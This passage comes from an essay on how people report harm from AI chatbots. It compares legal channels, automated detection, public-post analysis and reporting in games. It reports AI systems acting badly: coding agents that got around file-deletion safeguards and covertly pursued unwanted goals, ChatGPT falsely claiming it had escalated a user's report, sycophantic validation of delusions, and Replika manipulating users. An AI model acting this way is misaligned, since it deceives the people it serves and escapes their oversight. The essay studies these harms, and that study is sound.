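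The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and the most powerful general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, the deadline is two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death and 15 days in most other cases. These reports go to national authorities, while those about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them, which weakens the main advantage of having an outside body.

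Ordinary people can't file these company reports, but Article 85 of the Act lets anyone who has grounds to think that someone has broken its rules complain to a market surveillance authority. This is a national agency that checks whether products comply with the law. It must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the person to a decision. The complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, so harm alone is not enough.

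The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to guaranteeing an answer. Article 16 requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to let anyone notify them of content they consider illegal. If the notice includes contact details, the company must confirm receipt without undue delay, then tell the person what it decided and how to challenge the decision. This makes follow-up more visible, but the conflict of interest remains because the reply comes from the company. Article 53 also lets users complain to a national regulator if they think the company has broken the Act, and entitles them to appropriate information about the complaint's status.

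It is unclear whether these duties cover a chatbot's private answers. A chat shared through a public link looks much like other hosted content. In a private chat, the user provides the questions but the model writes the answers, so a company can argue that it isn't storing information from a user. A user could reply that the company keeps the whole conversation at the user's request and that the answers depend on what the user typed. Even if that argument succeeds, the duties apply only to illegal content, and a cruel or dangerous answer may be legal. OpenAI's near silence in the CCDH test may therefore not have been a breach.

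| Law | Can an ordinary user report? | Does the user have a right to an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, to the state, about critical safety incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | No, companies report | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 complaints | Yes, to a national authority, about a breach of the Act | Not to a decision; the authority sets its own procedure |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 16 notices | Yes, to the company, about illegal content | Yes, to a receipt and a decision, if the Act covers the content |
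| EU Digital Services Act, Article 53 complaints | Yes, to a national regulator, about a breach by the service | To information about the complaint's status, under national law |

### What an outside body can't do

Users can report to an outside body only if they have heard of it. The developer's thumbs-down button is on the same screen as the harmful answer, but California's portal belongs to an emergency office that few people would associate with chatbots, and a European may have to find out which national authority handles AI complaints. Developers could solve much of this problem by putting a link to the outside body beside their own report button, but they have little reason to unless a law requires it.

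Outside bodies are also often slow. If a chatbot is encouraging someone to stop taking medication today, the developer could intervene within minutes, while an agency might take weeks to open the complaint. JCOTS warns that state attorneys general often lack resources and have many other consumer problems to handle. It also found that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law. More staff would cost money, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though they think the benefits probably exceed the cost.

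The developer has the best evidence because it can look up the whole conversation, the version of the model and any warnings from its own safety software. An outside body starts with whatever the reporter sends, which may be three screenshots from a chat that lasted a month. A regulator with legal powers can demand the rest, but a charity or the operators of an incident database can only ask for it. An outside body also can't change the model. It can press the developer through publicity, fines or a lawsuit, but it may never learn whether the pressure worked, as Mozilla found with YouTube.

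Sending each report to both the developer and an outside body could answer most of these objections. The developer could deal with the emergency while the outside body kept its own copy and checked what the company did. Users would have more to do only if the two used separate forms, which is the problem FLARE-AI is meant to solve. But some people would hesitate to share an intimate conversation with a government agency, and others would worry about what the developer might do if it knew they had complained.

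Like a developer, an outside body needs a reputation for competence and good motives to earn users' trust, but most Americans in the Pew survey had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI. People who wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots could see no more follow-up than those who wrote to OpenAI. None of the proposals includes evidence that users would report more harm to someone other than the developer. They give better reasons to expect that someone would make good use of the reports that do arrive.

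Independent schemes can also run out of money. Many depend on grants from foundations, and the University of California researchers describe several that did not last. UberCheats, a browser extension that gathered evidence about drivers' pay, no longer exists. FairFare grew out of an earlier project called DriversSeat, and it is unclear whether anyone used the data that drivers had contributed to DriversSeat. Anyone who sends an outside body a record of a very distressing time in their life would need to know who will keep it, and for how long, if that body closes.

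## The case for finding harm without waiting for reports

Even with a trusted developer, a clear form and an independent regulator, reporting depends on somebody deciding to send a report. Someone planning suicide is unlikely to look for a form, and someone who believes a chatbot's conspiracy theory sees nothing to report. If serious harm keeps people from reporting, companies and researchers will have to look for it themselves.

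Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. Her family couldn't have reported a danger they didn't know about. The same article cites OpenAI's estimate that, in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people. ChatGPT may not have harmed most of them, and Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect or measure.

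Delusions show a similar gap. In October 2025, researchers knew of at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots, according to Fortune. Sharma and colleagues found the roughly 700 Claude conversations in data from a single week, without relying on anyone to report them. The false beliefs in those conversations were probably often much milder than a delusional spiral.

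There are two main ways to search for harm without waiting for reports. One is automated detection, in which software scans conversations for signs of harm. Normally only the company that holds the conversations can do this. The other is to collect public posts and app reviews, which outsiders can do.

### Detection in games

Activision, which publishes the shooting game Call of Duty, uses one automated system to detect harassment and derogatory language in the game's text chat and usernames, and another to detect them in voice chat. The text system works in near real time and blocked more than 45 million messages between November 2023 and October 2024, according to Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report*. Players don't have to report an insult if the software blocks it before they see it.

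Activision also says that exposure to disruptive voice chat fell by 43% between January and October 2024, and that 80% of the players it punished for voice chat had not reoffended as of July that year. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) counts more than 8 million warnings and 8.3 million punishments since the release of Black Ops 6 in October 2024. These are the company's own figures, and some players may have learned to evade the software instead of behaving better. Neither progress report gives the share of detected offences that players had also reported, so readers can't tell how many offences the software found that players had not reported.

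Chat-monitoring software catches abusive words but not a player who silently loses on purpose. It also works only in the languages and regions Activision supports. Activision therefore combines detection with player reports.

Harm is harder to detect in a chatbot than in Call of Duty. The game's software looks for words that break a code of conduct, but a chatbot can do serious harm with polite, encouraging sentences.

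### What classifiers found in Allan Brooks's conversations

A classifier is software that sorts text into categories, for example by deciding whether a message flatters the user. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers for studying emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations. After Brooks recovered from his delusion, Adler ran some of them on parts of Brooks's transcripts.

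Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. One such message might be harmless, since a person with a good idea deserves encouragement, but hundreds in a row are a warning sign when the user thinks he has to save the world.

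In *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, Landymore quotes Adler's conclusion that "the concerning signs were there" for anyone at OpenAI who had used the company's own tools. Brooks tried to report the harm only after his delusion had ended, but a classifier could have flagged the conversation weeks earlier. OpenAI had not committed to using these tools on real conversations, and Zeff found it unclear whether any were running while Brooks was talking to ChatGPT.

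The result doesn't show whether the tools could pick Brooks out from other users. Adler knew before he started that the conversation had gone badly wrong, and the published figures don't include a comparison with ordinary conversations. If ChatGPT also agreed with most users 85% of the time that spring, the agreement classifier would have flagged nearly everyone. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the tools on thousands of other conversations and count the false alarms.

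OpenAI has since developed broader methods, and its alignment blog describes AI judges that review millions of conversations in several languages, quote evidence of a problem and assess how it affected the user. Users complained explicitly about some of the problems, while others showed only in a subtle change in the user's tone. A few seemed imperceptible to users, so this method is especially useful for harm that people don't recognise. But the judge's findings are harder to check when the user sees no problem.

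Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations with Claude and labels each group, which can reveal uses that nobody had thought to look for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* notes that this information differs from harm reports, because a collection of all chats doesn't show which ones people considered harmful.

### From a flag to someone who acts

Detecting harm protects people only if it leads to action. Adam Raine's parents allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm and the company did not intervene (*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). They say the system gave 181 of these a confidence score above 50% and 23 a score above 90%. A reviewer could have read those 23 messages in a few minutes.

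If software screened all of ChatGPT's users, however, reviewers would face an enormous number of flags. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1,500 in every million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. Suppose the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For every million users, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12% of the people it flags would be at risk. With 900 million users, it would flag about 10 million people a week. Checking each one for five minutes would take more than 21,000 full-time reviewers.

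OpenAI's review team is tiny and can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. A higher threshold for flagging messages would reduce the workload but miss more people. The company could also look for a rising number of flags on one account. According to the lawsuit, flags on Raine's account rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to a later rate of more than 20 a week.

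Reviewers' options depend on who is in danger. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most*, published after the Raines sued, that it sends conversations about plans to harm others to a small team, which can ban accounts and refer cases to the police. To protect users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. A suicidal user might be grateful, since a visit from armed officers can be dangerous, but the policy left reviewers with fewer ways to help.

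OpenAI can also let software act on a flag without waiting for a person. GPT-5, released in 2025, can pass sensitive questions to a model that handles them more safely. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT important context from earlier conversations. A model can otherwise lose track of the start of a very long chat. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, performance on safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and 52% in cases of harm to others.

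The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could affect later conversations, for example if ChatGPT treats a novelist as suicidal because of something a character said. These tests measured ChatGPT's replies, not whether users were safer afterwards.

Another option is to alert someone close to the user. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact. An alert could have told the mother in the earlier example that her son was in danger before she happened to look at his phone. But in October 2026 a report found that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026). A parent who relies on such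 alerts may take silence to mean that all is well, so a missed alert can be worse than having no alerts.

Companies also have to know what to look for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. That March, executives were already receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, according to the copy on the MIT Media Lab website.

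In this case people noticed the problem before the company was looking for it, which weakens the argument that detection can replace reports. OpenAI could have learned from those emails what its software should look for. The investigation also shows that information alone may not be enough. Safety researchers suggested prompting heavy users to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small, and the company didn't adopt it until months later.

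### What people write in public

Outsiders who can't run classifiers on private conversations can still look for harm in what users publish. After people reported sexual harassment by the companion app Replika in 2023, researchers at Drexel University collected 35,105 negative reviews of the app from the Google Play Store. They identified about 800 that described harassment or other unwanted behaviour, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Companion Chatbots Linked to Rising Reports of Harassment and Harm*.

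In 22% of these cases, Replika persistently ignored boundaries the user had set, for example by restarting unwanted sexual conversations. In 13% it made unwanted requests to exchange photos, and in 11% users felt it was manipulating them into paying for a premium account. Users described such behaviour even when they had set Replika to act as a sibling or mentor.

The reviews also showed that complaints about unsolicited sexual photos rose sharply after Replika introduced a photo feature for premium accounts in 2023. A single complaint could hardly have shown that the new feature might be responsible. Other harassment complaints dated back to 2017 and were public, but nobody had examined them together until the researchers did so years later.

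The 800 cases are about 2.3% of the negative reviews, but this doesn't mean Replika harassed 2.3% of its users. The researchers left out positive reviews, and many users never write one. People who felt ashamed might not describe what happened under a public username. A short review rarely includes the conversation, so a reader usually can't check what the chatbot wrote or what came before it.

Social media posts sometimes include the conversation. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users or developers didn't want, and for related behaviour such as disobeying instructions. They looked for posts that mentioned AI and such behaviour and included a screenshot or a link to a shared chat. After an initial screening, they scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 on the strength of its evidence, kept those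 that scored at least 5, and merged posts about the same event.

Researchers identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,420 transcripts. Some caused real harm, such as when coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important work. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold. More discussion can't easily explain the whole increase, but wider use of AI agents might.

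This method can find technical failures that newspapers would ignore, often within minutes. News-based databases may take weeks to add an incident, and even the European Union gives companies days to report a serious one. Shared chat links are also strong evidence because the person posting them can't alter the conversation, whereas screenshots can be faked.

Posts on X are better for finding some harms than others. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose the site partly because many people who use AI at work post there. A programmer may share a screenshot of an agent that deleted his files, but a teenager is much less likely to post a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged him to hurt himself.

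The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how useful public complaints can be. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and that it hadn't caught this before launch. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped cause the fault, so if OpenAI had looked only at those, it might have judged the update a success.

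Users on social media, by contrast, posted examples in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed that the earth was flat. Some had provoked the bad answers on purpose, so their posts were closer to informal safety tests than to harm reports.

This fault was unusually easy to spot and share because it affected almost everyone and the examples were often funny or shocking. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* warns that social media exposes mainly the problems that can go viral. A fault that affects only people with a rare illness, or appears only after weeks of conversation, may never attract that attention.

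Complaints and reviews are also a kind of report, even if nobody sends them to the developer, because people have to notice that something is wrong and be willing to write about it. Collecting complaints and reviews can make up for a missing or confusing form, but it will miss the woman who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts.

Posts that aren't complaints can sometimes contain less direct signs of harm. The same researchers cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum that found a substantial rise in discussion of therapy, companionship and emotional support after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone following the forum could have noticed the rise almost as it happened. It wouldn't have shown that anyone had been harmed, but it would have been a good reason to start checking how ChatGPT treated people who were lonely or in distress.

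### What users lose and what software can't see

A company has to scan private conversations to find harm in them, and sometimes people have to read them. Michigan Public cites a survey in which three in ten American adults said they used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Some may use a chatbot because they don't want another person to know. If they learn that a stranger might read their messages, they could stop mentioning suicidal thoughts or switch to a product with no monitoring.

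The reaction to another kind of human review suggests that this concern is serious. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. Two users then proposed a class action accusing the company of misleading them about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In Europe, the company that collects people's data must tell them about such review, according to a 2025 court ruling cited in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

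These contractors weren't looking for people in danger, and users might accept human review more readily if it could save a life. A company could make review less intrusive by having software scan messages first, showing reviewers only the relevant ones, and hiding names until someone needs help. But each of these measures has a drawback. A reviewer who sees three messages without the rest of the conversation may misjudge whether the user is planning suicide or writing a story.

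Software also can't detect what happens offline. When Jane Doe's ex-boyfriend asked ChatGPT for a "psychological analysis" of her, the request alone might have looked like an attempt to understand a failed relationship, but Doe knew what he was doing with the results. The harm to her came from his use of ChatGPT, so scanning her own account would have found nothing.

The mother can also see things that OpenAI can't, such as whether her son has stopped eating or has injured himself, and she may know that he never writes fiction. If he closes the app and hurts himself an hour later, the software may be unable to distinguish that conversation from one he ended because he felt better.

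Detection can also leave the harmed person without an answer. Software that interrupted Brooks's delusion in its first week would have helped him far more than a thoughtful reply to his emails at the end. But if it had only flagged the conversation for OpenAI's engineers to study, he would have learned nothing and might have gone on believing ChatGPT. In 2025 Call of Duty announced that players who report someone would receive a confirmation and a notice once the report had been processed. If software detected the abuse without a report, the harmed player would get neither.

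## Where the comparison with games holds and where it fails

Developer reputation, openness about outcomes and community alignment shaped gamers' belief in reporting. The evidence for this came mainly from people who had reported strangers for spoiling a match. These factors may work differently for a parent who reports a chatbot for encouraging self-harm.

### What carries over

Neither a gamer nor an AI user can see what happens to a report, so both judge by what they know of the company. A companion user interviewed by Eom and colleagues found that a chatbot would refuse a request several times and then carry it out on about the fifth attempt. The user thought the developers must know about this and took it as a sign that the restrictions were insincere. The 19-year-old gamer who suspected that companies keep their rules vague on purpose was also guessing at motives he didn't know.

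A single report rarely leads to action in either setting. The gamers believed that companies usually punish players only for a sustained pattern of bad behaviour, except in the most egregious or easily detected cases. One wanted companies to rely on "a huge pool of complaints" for fairness. An AI developer also has reason to be cautious, since one bad answer may be a fluke and a change that prevents it could make other answers worse.

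People can also get used to harm. Some gamers saw toxicity as simply part of League of Legends or Call of Duty, and Yin and colleagues warn that people who stop believing a community can improve lose one of their main reasons to report. AI users might similarly come to accept dangerous answers if they often hear that chatbots sometimes make things up, which is roughly what OpenAI's support staff told Allan Brooks.

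### The company judges its own product

When a player reports an insult, the developer judges a dispute between two customers. It may lose money by banning one of them, but it didn't write the insult. When someone reports a chatbot for encouraging self-harm, the developer has to judge its own product. This conflict of interest is the main argument for outside bodies, and it also raises the standard a developer's reputation has to meet. Like players, AI users need to believe that the company is competent and will spend money on moderation, but they also need to believe that it will admit a fault that could lead to a lawsuit.

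Openness is also riskier for an AI company. Telling users that it punished a player makes a game company look good, but an admission that a model gave a teenager dangerous advice could become evidence in court. Staff might therefore send a vague reply even when they take a report seriously, which users could mistake for indifference.

Chatbot users may also be less united than players about what counts as harmful. Most players want cheats removed, but many chatbot users enjoy the agreeable behaviour that someone else reports as harmful.

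Players sometimes accuse the developer. In 2004 a glitch in the online game Star Wars Galaxies let people counterfeit its currency. The moderators couldn't tell the counterfeiters from players who had received the money innocently, so they banned everyone who had it. *Trust, Play, and Platforms* (Bradshaw and Jackson, 2026) reports that friends of the banned players filled the game's spaceports with protest messages, and the moderators responded by teleporting the protesters' characters into space. After another such clash, large numbers of players left. These protests resemble reports of harm from AI more than complaints about another player's insults do, because the company was judging its own decision. But the protesters could gather in one place and see how many others agreed with them, which chatbot users can't do inside the product.

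AI harm can also involve a human wrongdoer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, describe four roles that the companion app Replika played in harmful conversations: perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler. The role depends on how much the AI did to start the behaviour and how directly it took part. If a user wants to harass someone and a chatbot helps, anyone who reports it is accusing both the user and the product.

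### A fix instead of a ban

One gamer said reporting gives a player "some amount of power" because it can get someone penalised. Bradshaw and Jackson suggest that game companies may be more likely than social media companies to act against accounts, because abuse in a game usually happens live. A chatbot has no account to suspend, but its developer can add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. Any of these may take months and will affect other users.

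The withdrawal of GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many lawsuits against OpenAI, shows how hard it is to connect a fix with a report. According to *Батьки хворої жінки подають до суду на OpenAI за шкідливі поради* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, one day after the death of Bowen Wang, a programmer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT taught her to reduce her seizure medication and hide this from her doctors.

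Eom and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's retirement to product consolidation and improved customisation. People who had reported the model in 2025 therefore could not know whether they had contributed to its removal. Even a company that acts on harm reports may get little credit, so its reputation and users' expectation that reporting will help may not improve. A company could tell people who reported a problem that its staff had reproduced it, or later publish which kinds of complaint had led to a change, but it could rarely tell one person honestly that their report was the cause.

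Some users wanted to keep the model. After an earlier switch away from GPT-4o, one participant in the companion study said it felt like their companion was "being ripped out of my arms". Another suspected that OpenAI was presenting a cost-cutting measure as concern for users. Most players lose nothing when a stranger is banned, but changing a model can take away something that other users value, so disagreement about what a report should lead to matters more for AI than for games.

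Correcting a model improves its behavior with everyone, while a banned player can open a new account within minutes. A parent who thinks a fix is likely therefore has a stronger reason to report than a player who expects the offender to evade another ban.

### No other witness

Several of the ten players in a League of Legends match may see the same abuse, whereas a chatbot conversation usually involves one person. If a chatbot harms 500 people in the same way, each may think it was a one-off. The gamers expected companies to act when several people reported the same player, but someone alone with a chatbot has no teammates to back up the report and can't tell whether other users would agree.

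Users can find one another afterwards. Zhang and colleagues collected 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts about Replika from a public Reddit forum, covering 2017 to 2023, and identified harmful behaviour by the AI in 10,371 of them. Users chose what to post, so this 29.3% is not the share of all Replika conversations that were harmful, but it shows that many people will share a bad experience once they have somewhere to discuss it. However, people who leave sympathetic comments on Reddit don't add to the number of harm reports unless they also contact the developer.

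However, an AI developer has less need than a game company for a second report to confirm the first. It can often look up the whole conversation, whereas a game company may struggle to tell whether someone lost a match on purpose or just played badly. One report can be enough to establish what a chatbot wrote, though not how often it writes such things. A user who knows this could reasonably expect more from a single report than a gamer would, and be more annoyed if the developer doesn't respond.

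### Who has to make the report

A gamer who reports an insult is usually well enough to press a button and move on. A person harmed by a chatbot may be a child or someone having a breakdown, and sometimes a relative has to report the harm for them.

The Human Line, a support group that Brooks helped found, collected accounts of harm through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, sent between August 2025 and February 2026. The people affected wrote 95 of them. Of the 90 written by others, 40 came from first-degree relatives, such as parents or siblings, and 27 came from partners.

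Raters with clinical experience looked for signs that the affected person had lost insight, meaning the person no longer recognised their beliefs as a symptom of illness. They found such signs in 60% of second-hand accounts and 22% of first-hand ones. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people without insight may be less able to recognise or report what is happening to them, although relatives may also have written mainly about the most severe cases. All four accounts of a death by suicide were second-hand.

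The researchers also excluded a larger share of first-hand accounts (42 of 137) than second-hand ones (10 of 100) because they were empty, duplicated or lacked detail. Some of the people who sent the excluded first-hand accounts may have been too unwell to explain themselves, and others may just have been careless.

Twelve of the first-hand accounts came from people under 18, while only one second-hand account was about someone under 18. Some children evidently report harm themselves, and their parents may not know about it. Everyone in this sample had found a support group and chosen to write to it, so we can't tell from these figures how many people stay silent or whether anyone also told the developer.

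A person in crisis may ask the chatbot for help instead of reporting it. In one complaint that Gizmodo obtained from the Federal Trade Commission, a user in Washington had asked ChatGPT whether they were hallucinating, and ChatGPT told them they were not. A developer's good reputation or quick acknowledgment of a report would not have helped this user at that moment, because they were relying on the product to tell them whether anything was wrong.

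Trust in the developer can matter to a relative, but a relative who doesn't use the product may know the company only from the news, and may have more urgent things to do than report. In an account in the AI Incident Database, a man told his wife to talk to ChatGPT herself so that she would understand his discovery, but she saw only flattery. She and a friend went out to buy petrol for the drive to hospital, returned to find his life in danger, and called an ambulance.

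For bereaved people, a public admission may matter far more than a private status update on a report. The title of 404 Media's *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* suggests that Megan Jones, whose former partner Austin Gordon died by suicide after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, wants to warn the public. Others go to court. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three lawsuits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

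Users who are attached to a chatbot may not think of contacting the company. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?*, analysed 146 posts about harmful conflicts with AI companions, such as discriminatory or controlling remarks. They then gave 22 users a browser tool that suggested responses to such conflicts and studied how they used it for a week. The users treated the conflicts like quarrels in a relationship, explaining why they were hurt and setting boundaries. But the companion could forget or override a boundary, and it could apologise on request without anyone taking responsibility. An apology might still satisfy someone who would otherwise have reported the harm, as ChatGPT's false claim to have escalated Brooks's report could have.

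An attached user may also fear that a report would lead the company to change their companion. One participant in Eom and colleagues' study supported safeguards against suicide but objected to any that would "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Suppose a user would rather put up with occasional cruelty than have the company alter their companion, and values that change at −20 points. More faith in the company's willingness to act then gives this user a reason not to report. If it raises their estimate of the chance that a report will cause the change from 5% to 50%, the expected value of reporting falls from −1 to −10, before counting any effort.

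### What a report gives away

A player who reports an insult reveals very little, since other players may have heard it too, but an AI user may have to hand over an intimate conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied chat logs that include repeated sexual role-play and a user who came to believe that they had to kill OpenAI employees. Reporting that user's conversation to OpenAI would mean showing its staff a threat against them. The logs came from people who said chatbots had harmed them and through the Human Line, so even this study depended on people being willing to share them.

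Using an AI companion can itself carry a stigma. One participant in the companion study posted a screenshot of a conversation and deleted it within two hours because of harassment. She had also received death and rape threats. Another participant, a therapist, said their support group had called them "double-crazy". People who expect this reaction may avoid any reporting channel where a stranger will see their name with their conversation.

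Several participants had more or less given up on keeping their data from companies. One said "that genie is out of the bottle". The developer already has the conversation, but a report adds the chance that a person will read it and judge the sender. An anonymous channel would reduce the fear of being judged but make it harder for the company to reply.

A report can also reveal that the user broke the rules. When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, the company replied that he had broken its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PolitiFact. OpenAI said this in its court defence, not in response to a harm report, but people who read about it could reasonably worry that reporting a conversation about suicide would mean admitting a violation. A gamer who reports an insult after insulting the other player back takes a similar risk, but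 would probably lose an account at worst.

For these users, a developer's reputation depends on how it treats people who report as well as whether it fixes the problem. After a moderator suggested that the Replika user had tried to get around the safeguards, that user would have little reason to expect sympathy next time. Developers also have to explain their response more privately than game companies do, because a reporter may want a full explanation without anyone else learning of the report.

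### Learning from experience

Regular gamers may file dozens of reports and gradually learn how often they work. Most people will never have a serious incident with an AI product, and those who do may report only one. A developer's reputation therefore probably matters more to AI users than to gamers, although the studies of gamers and AI users did not test this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player gives what she has heard about a company as much weight as ten past reports, three of which succeeded. She starts by expecting a 30% chance of success. If she then files 20 reports and two succeed, a simple way of combining her old belief with the new evidence lowers her estimate to (3 + 2) ÷ (10 + 20), or about 17%. Two-thirds of the weight in that estimate comes from her own experience.

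Suppose an AI user expects a reply to 3 in 10 reports, based entirely on what they have heard, and gives that estimate the weight of ten reports. If they file one report and hear nothing, their estimate falls only to 3 ÷ (10 + 1), or about 27%, and ten-elevenths of the weight still comes from what they had heard. A developer that improves its replies would gain the trust of game players who report regularly fairly quickly, but most AI users would learn of the improvement only if somebody told them.

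People may not weigh all evidence equally, however. One cold reply during a crisis could count for more than 20 routine notices. Someone who uses a companion app every day might also report minor problems often and learn from the results, much as gamers do.

### Two reports side by side

The 23-year-old gamer who reported sexist comments and Jane Doe, who told OpenAI about her ex-boyfriend, both wanted a company to stop a man from abusing them. Doe was not a relative, but many relatives would recognise her position. She had watched her ex-boyfriend become delusional and had urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a professional. The details of her case are allegations by her lawyers at Edelson PC, not court findings.

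| | The gamer | Jane Doe |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what she reports | A stranger in the match | Her ex-boyfriend, and a chatbot that she said was validating his delusions |
| What evidence she has | The comments themselves | Documents and emails he had sent her, but not his chats |
| How she reports | A few clicks | A detailed email to two OpenAI addresses |
| Who could support her report | Other players in the match | Family, friends and managers who had received his documents |
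| What she hears | Sometimes a notice that the company punished the player | A sympathetic reply the next day, then nothing |
| What she can do if it fails | Mute him and leave after the match | Change her daily routine and seek a protective order |

Doe's report should have been one of the easier ones for an AI company to handle, because the man she reported had an account that OpenAI could ban. Her lawyers say OpenAI had already closed it once, in August 2025, after its software flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". OpenAI rejected his appeal, then restored the account the next day and apologised to him. He later emailed OpenAI's staff a link to a "behavioral score report" about Doe that ChatGPT had written. By the time she complained in November, OpenAI had its own flag, his emails and her description of the stalking.

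The Dota 2 player who saw each report as part of a "paper trail" would have expected that record to help the next person who complained, but if the allegations are true, such a record didn't help Doe.

Visible follow-up would have mattered more to Doe than to the gamer. A punishment notice gives a player some satisfaction and a reason to report again. Doe needed to know whether a man who frightened her could still use ChatGPT, because that affected how much danger she was in. She also had less choice about whether to trust the company, because closing an account of her own wouldn't have protected her the way quitting the game would protect the gamer.

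Banning the man would not have addressed her other complaint. She had told OpenAI that ChatGPT's authoritative-looking documents were reinforcing his beliefs, and ChatGPT could do the same for another user. The mother in Utah who wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about her delusional son complained only about ChatGPT, not about another user. The only person OpenAI could have banned was her son. ChatGPT had already told him that his parents were dangerous, and he might have believed it even more if he learned that they had caused his ban.

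### Grave harms in games

A defender of the comparison could object to contrasting the worst AI cases with everyday rudeness in games. Adults also use games to groom children, and players threaten one another and publish home addresses. Reports of these harms might have much more in common with reports about AI than reports of rudeness do.

Kowert and Kilmer (2024), in *Perceptions of Harm in Online Gaming*, surveyed 100 players and 34 people who work on player safety. The professionals encountered several serious harms more often than the players did, including child sexual abuse material, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details) and swatting (a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they encountered threats of violence.

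Kowert and Kilmer think safety teams may be shielding players from the worst material, but accept that constant exposure could distort the professionals' view. Part of the gap may also come from the questions, because players rated what they encountered in games, while professionals rated what they encountered at work, where the worst cases are likely to end up.

For many of the obstacles to reporting, harm from an AI product is more like grooming in a game than like an insult. Grooming often happens in private messages, where no other player can see it. The child may feel attached to the adult, ashamed of the conversation or afraid of punishment for lying about their age. A parent may be the first to recognise the harm, as the mother in the earlier example was when she looked at her son's phone. The gamers also thought that a company might act on the worst cases after a single report, without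 waiting for a pattern.

But the groomer is still a person whom the company can ban and report to the police. A parent might blame the company for letting strangers message children, but staff can act against the groomer without first accepting that criticism. A chatbot developer has to examine its own product to deal with a model that encourages self-harm.

The better comparison also has less evidence about trust. The gamers whom Yin and colleagues interviewed talked mainly about team games and everyday toxicity, and a player who doesn't mind when a report about an insult is ignored may react very differently when a report about grooming is ignored. Kowert and Kilmer suggest that people may file fewer useful reports when players and companies disagree about safety, but they asked how common and severe the harms were, not whether anyone had reported them.

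Players' and professionals' answers suggest that community alignment matters less for the gravest harms in games. The two groups agreed more about the seriousness of social harms, such as doxxing and sexual harassment, than about the seriousness of disruptive play. A parent who finds evidence of grooming can be fairly sure that the company will agree it is wrong. It is harder to be sure of this for someone whose husband believes that a chatbot has revealed a spiritual truth to him, because the same messages might look like comfort to another user and to the person who reads the report.

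## Whether reputation and follow-up change how many people report

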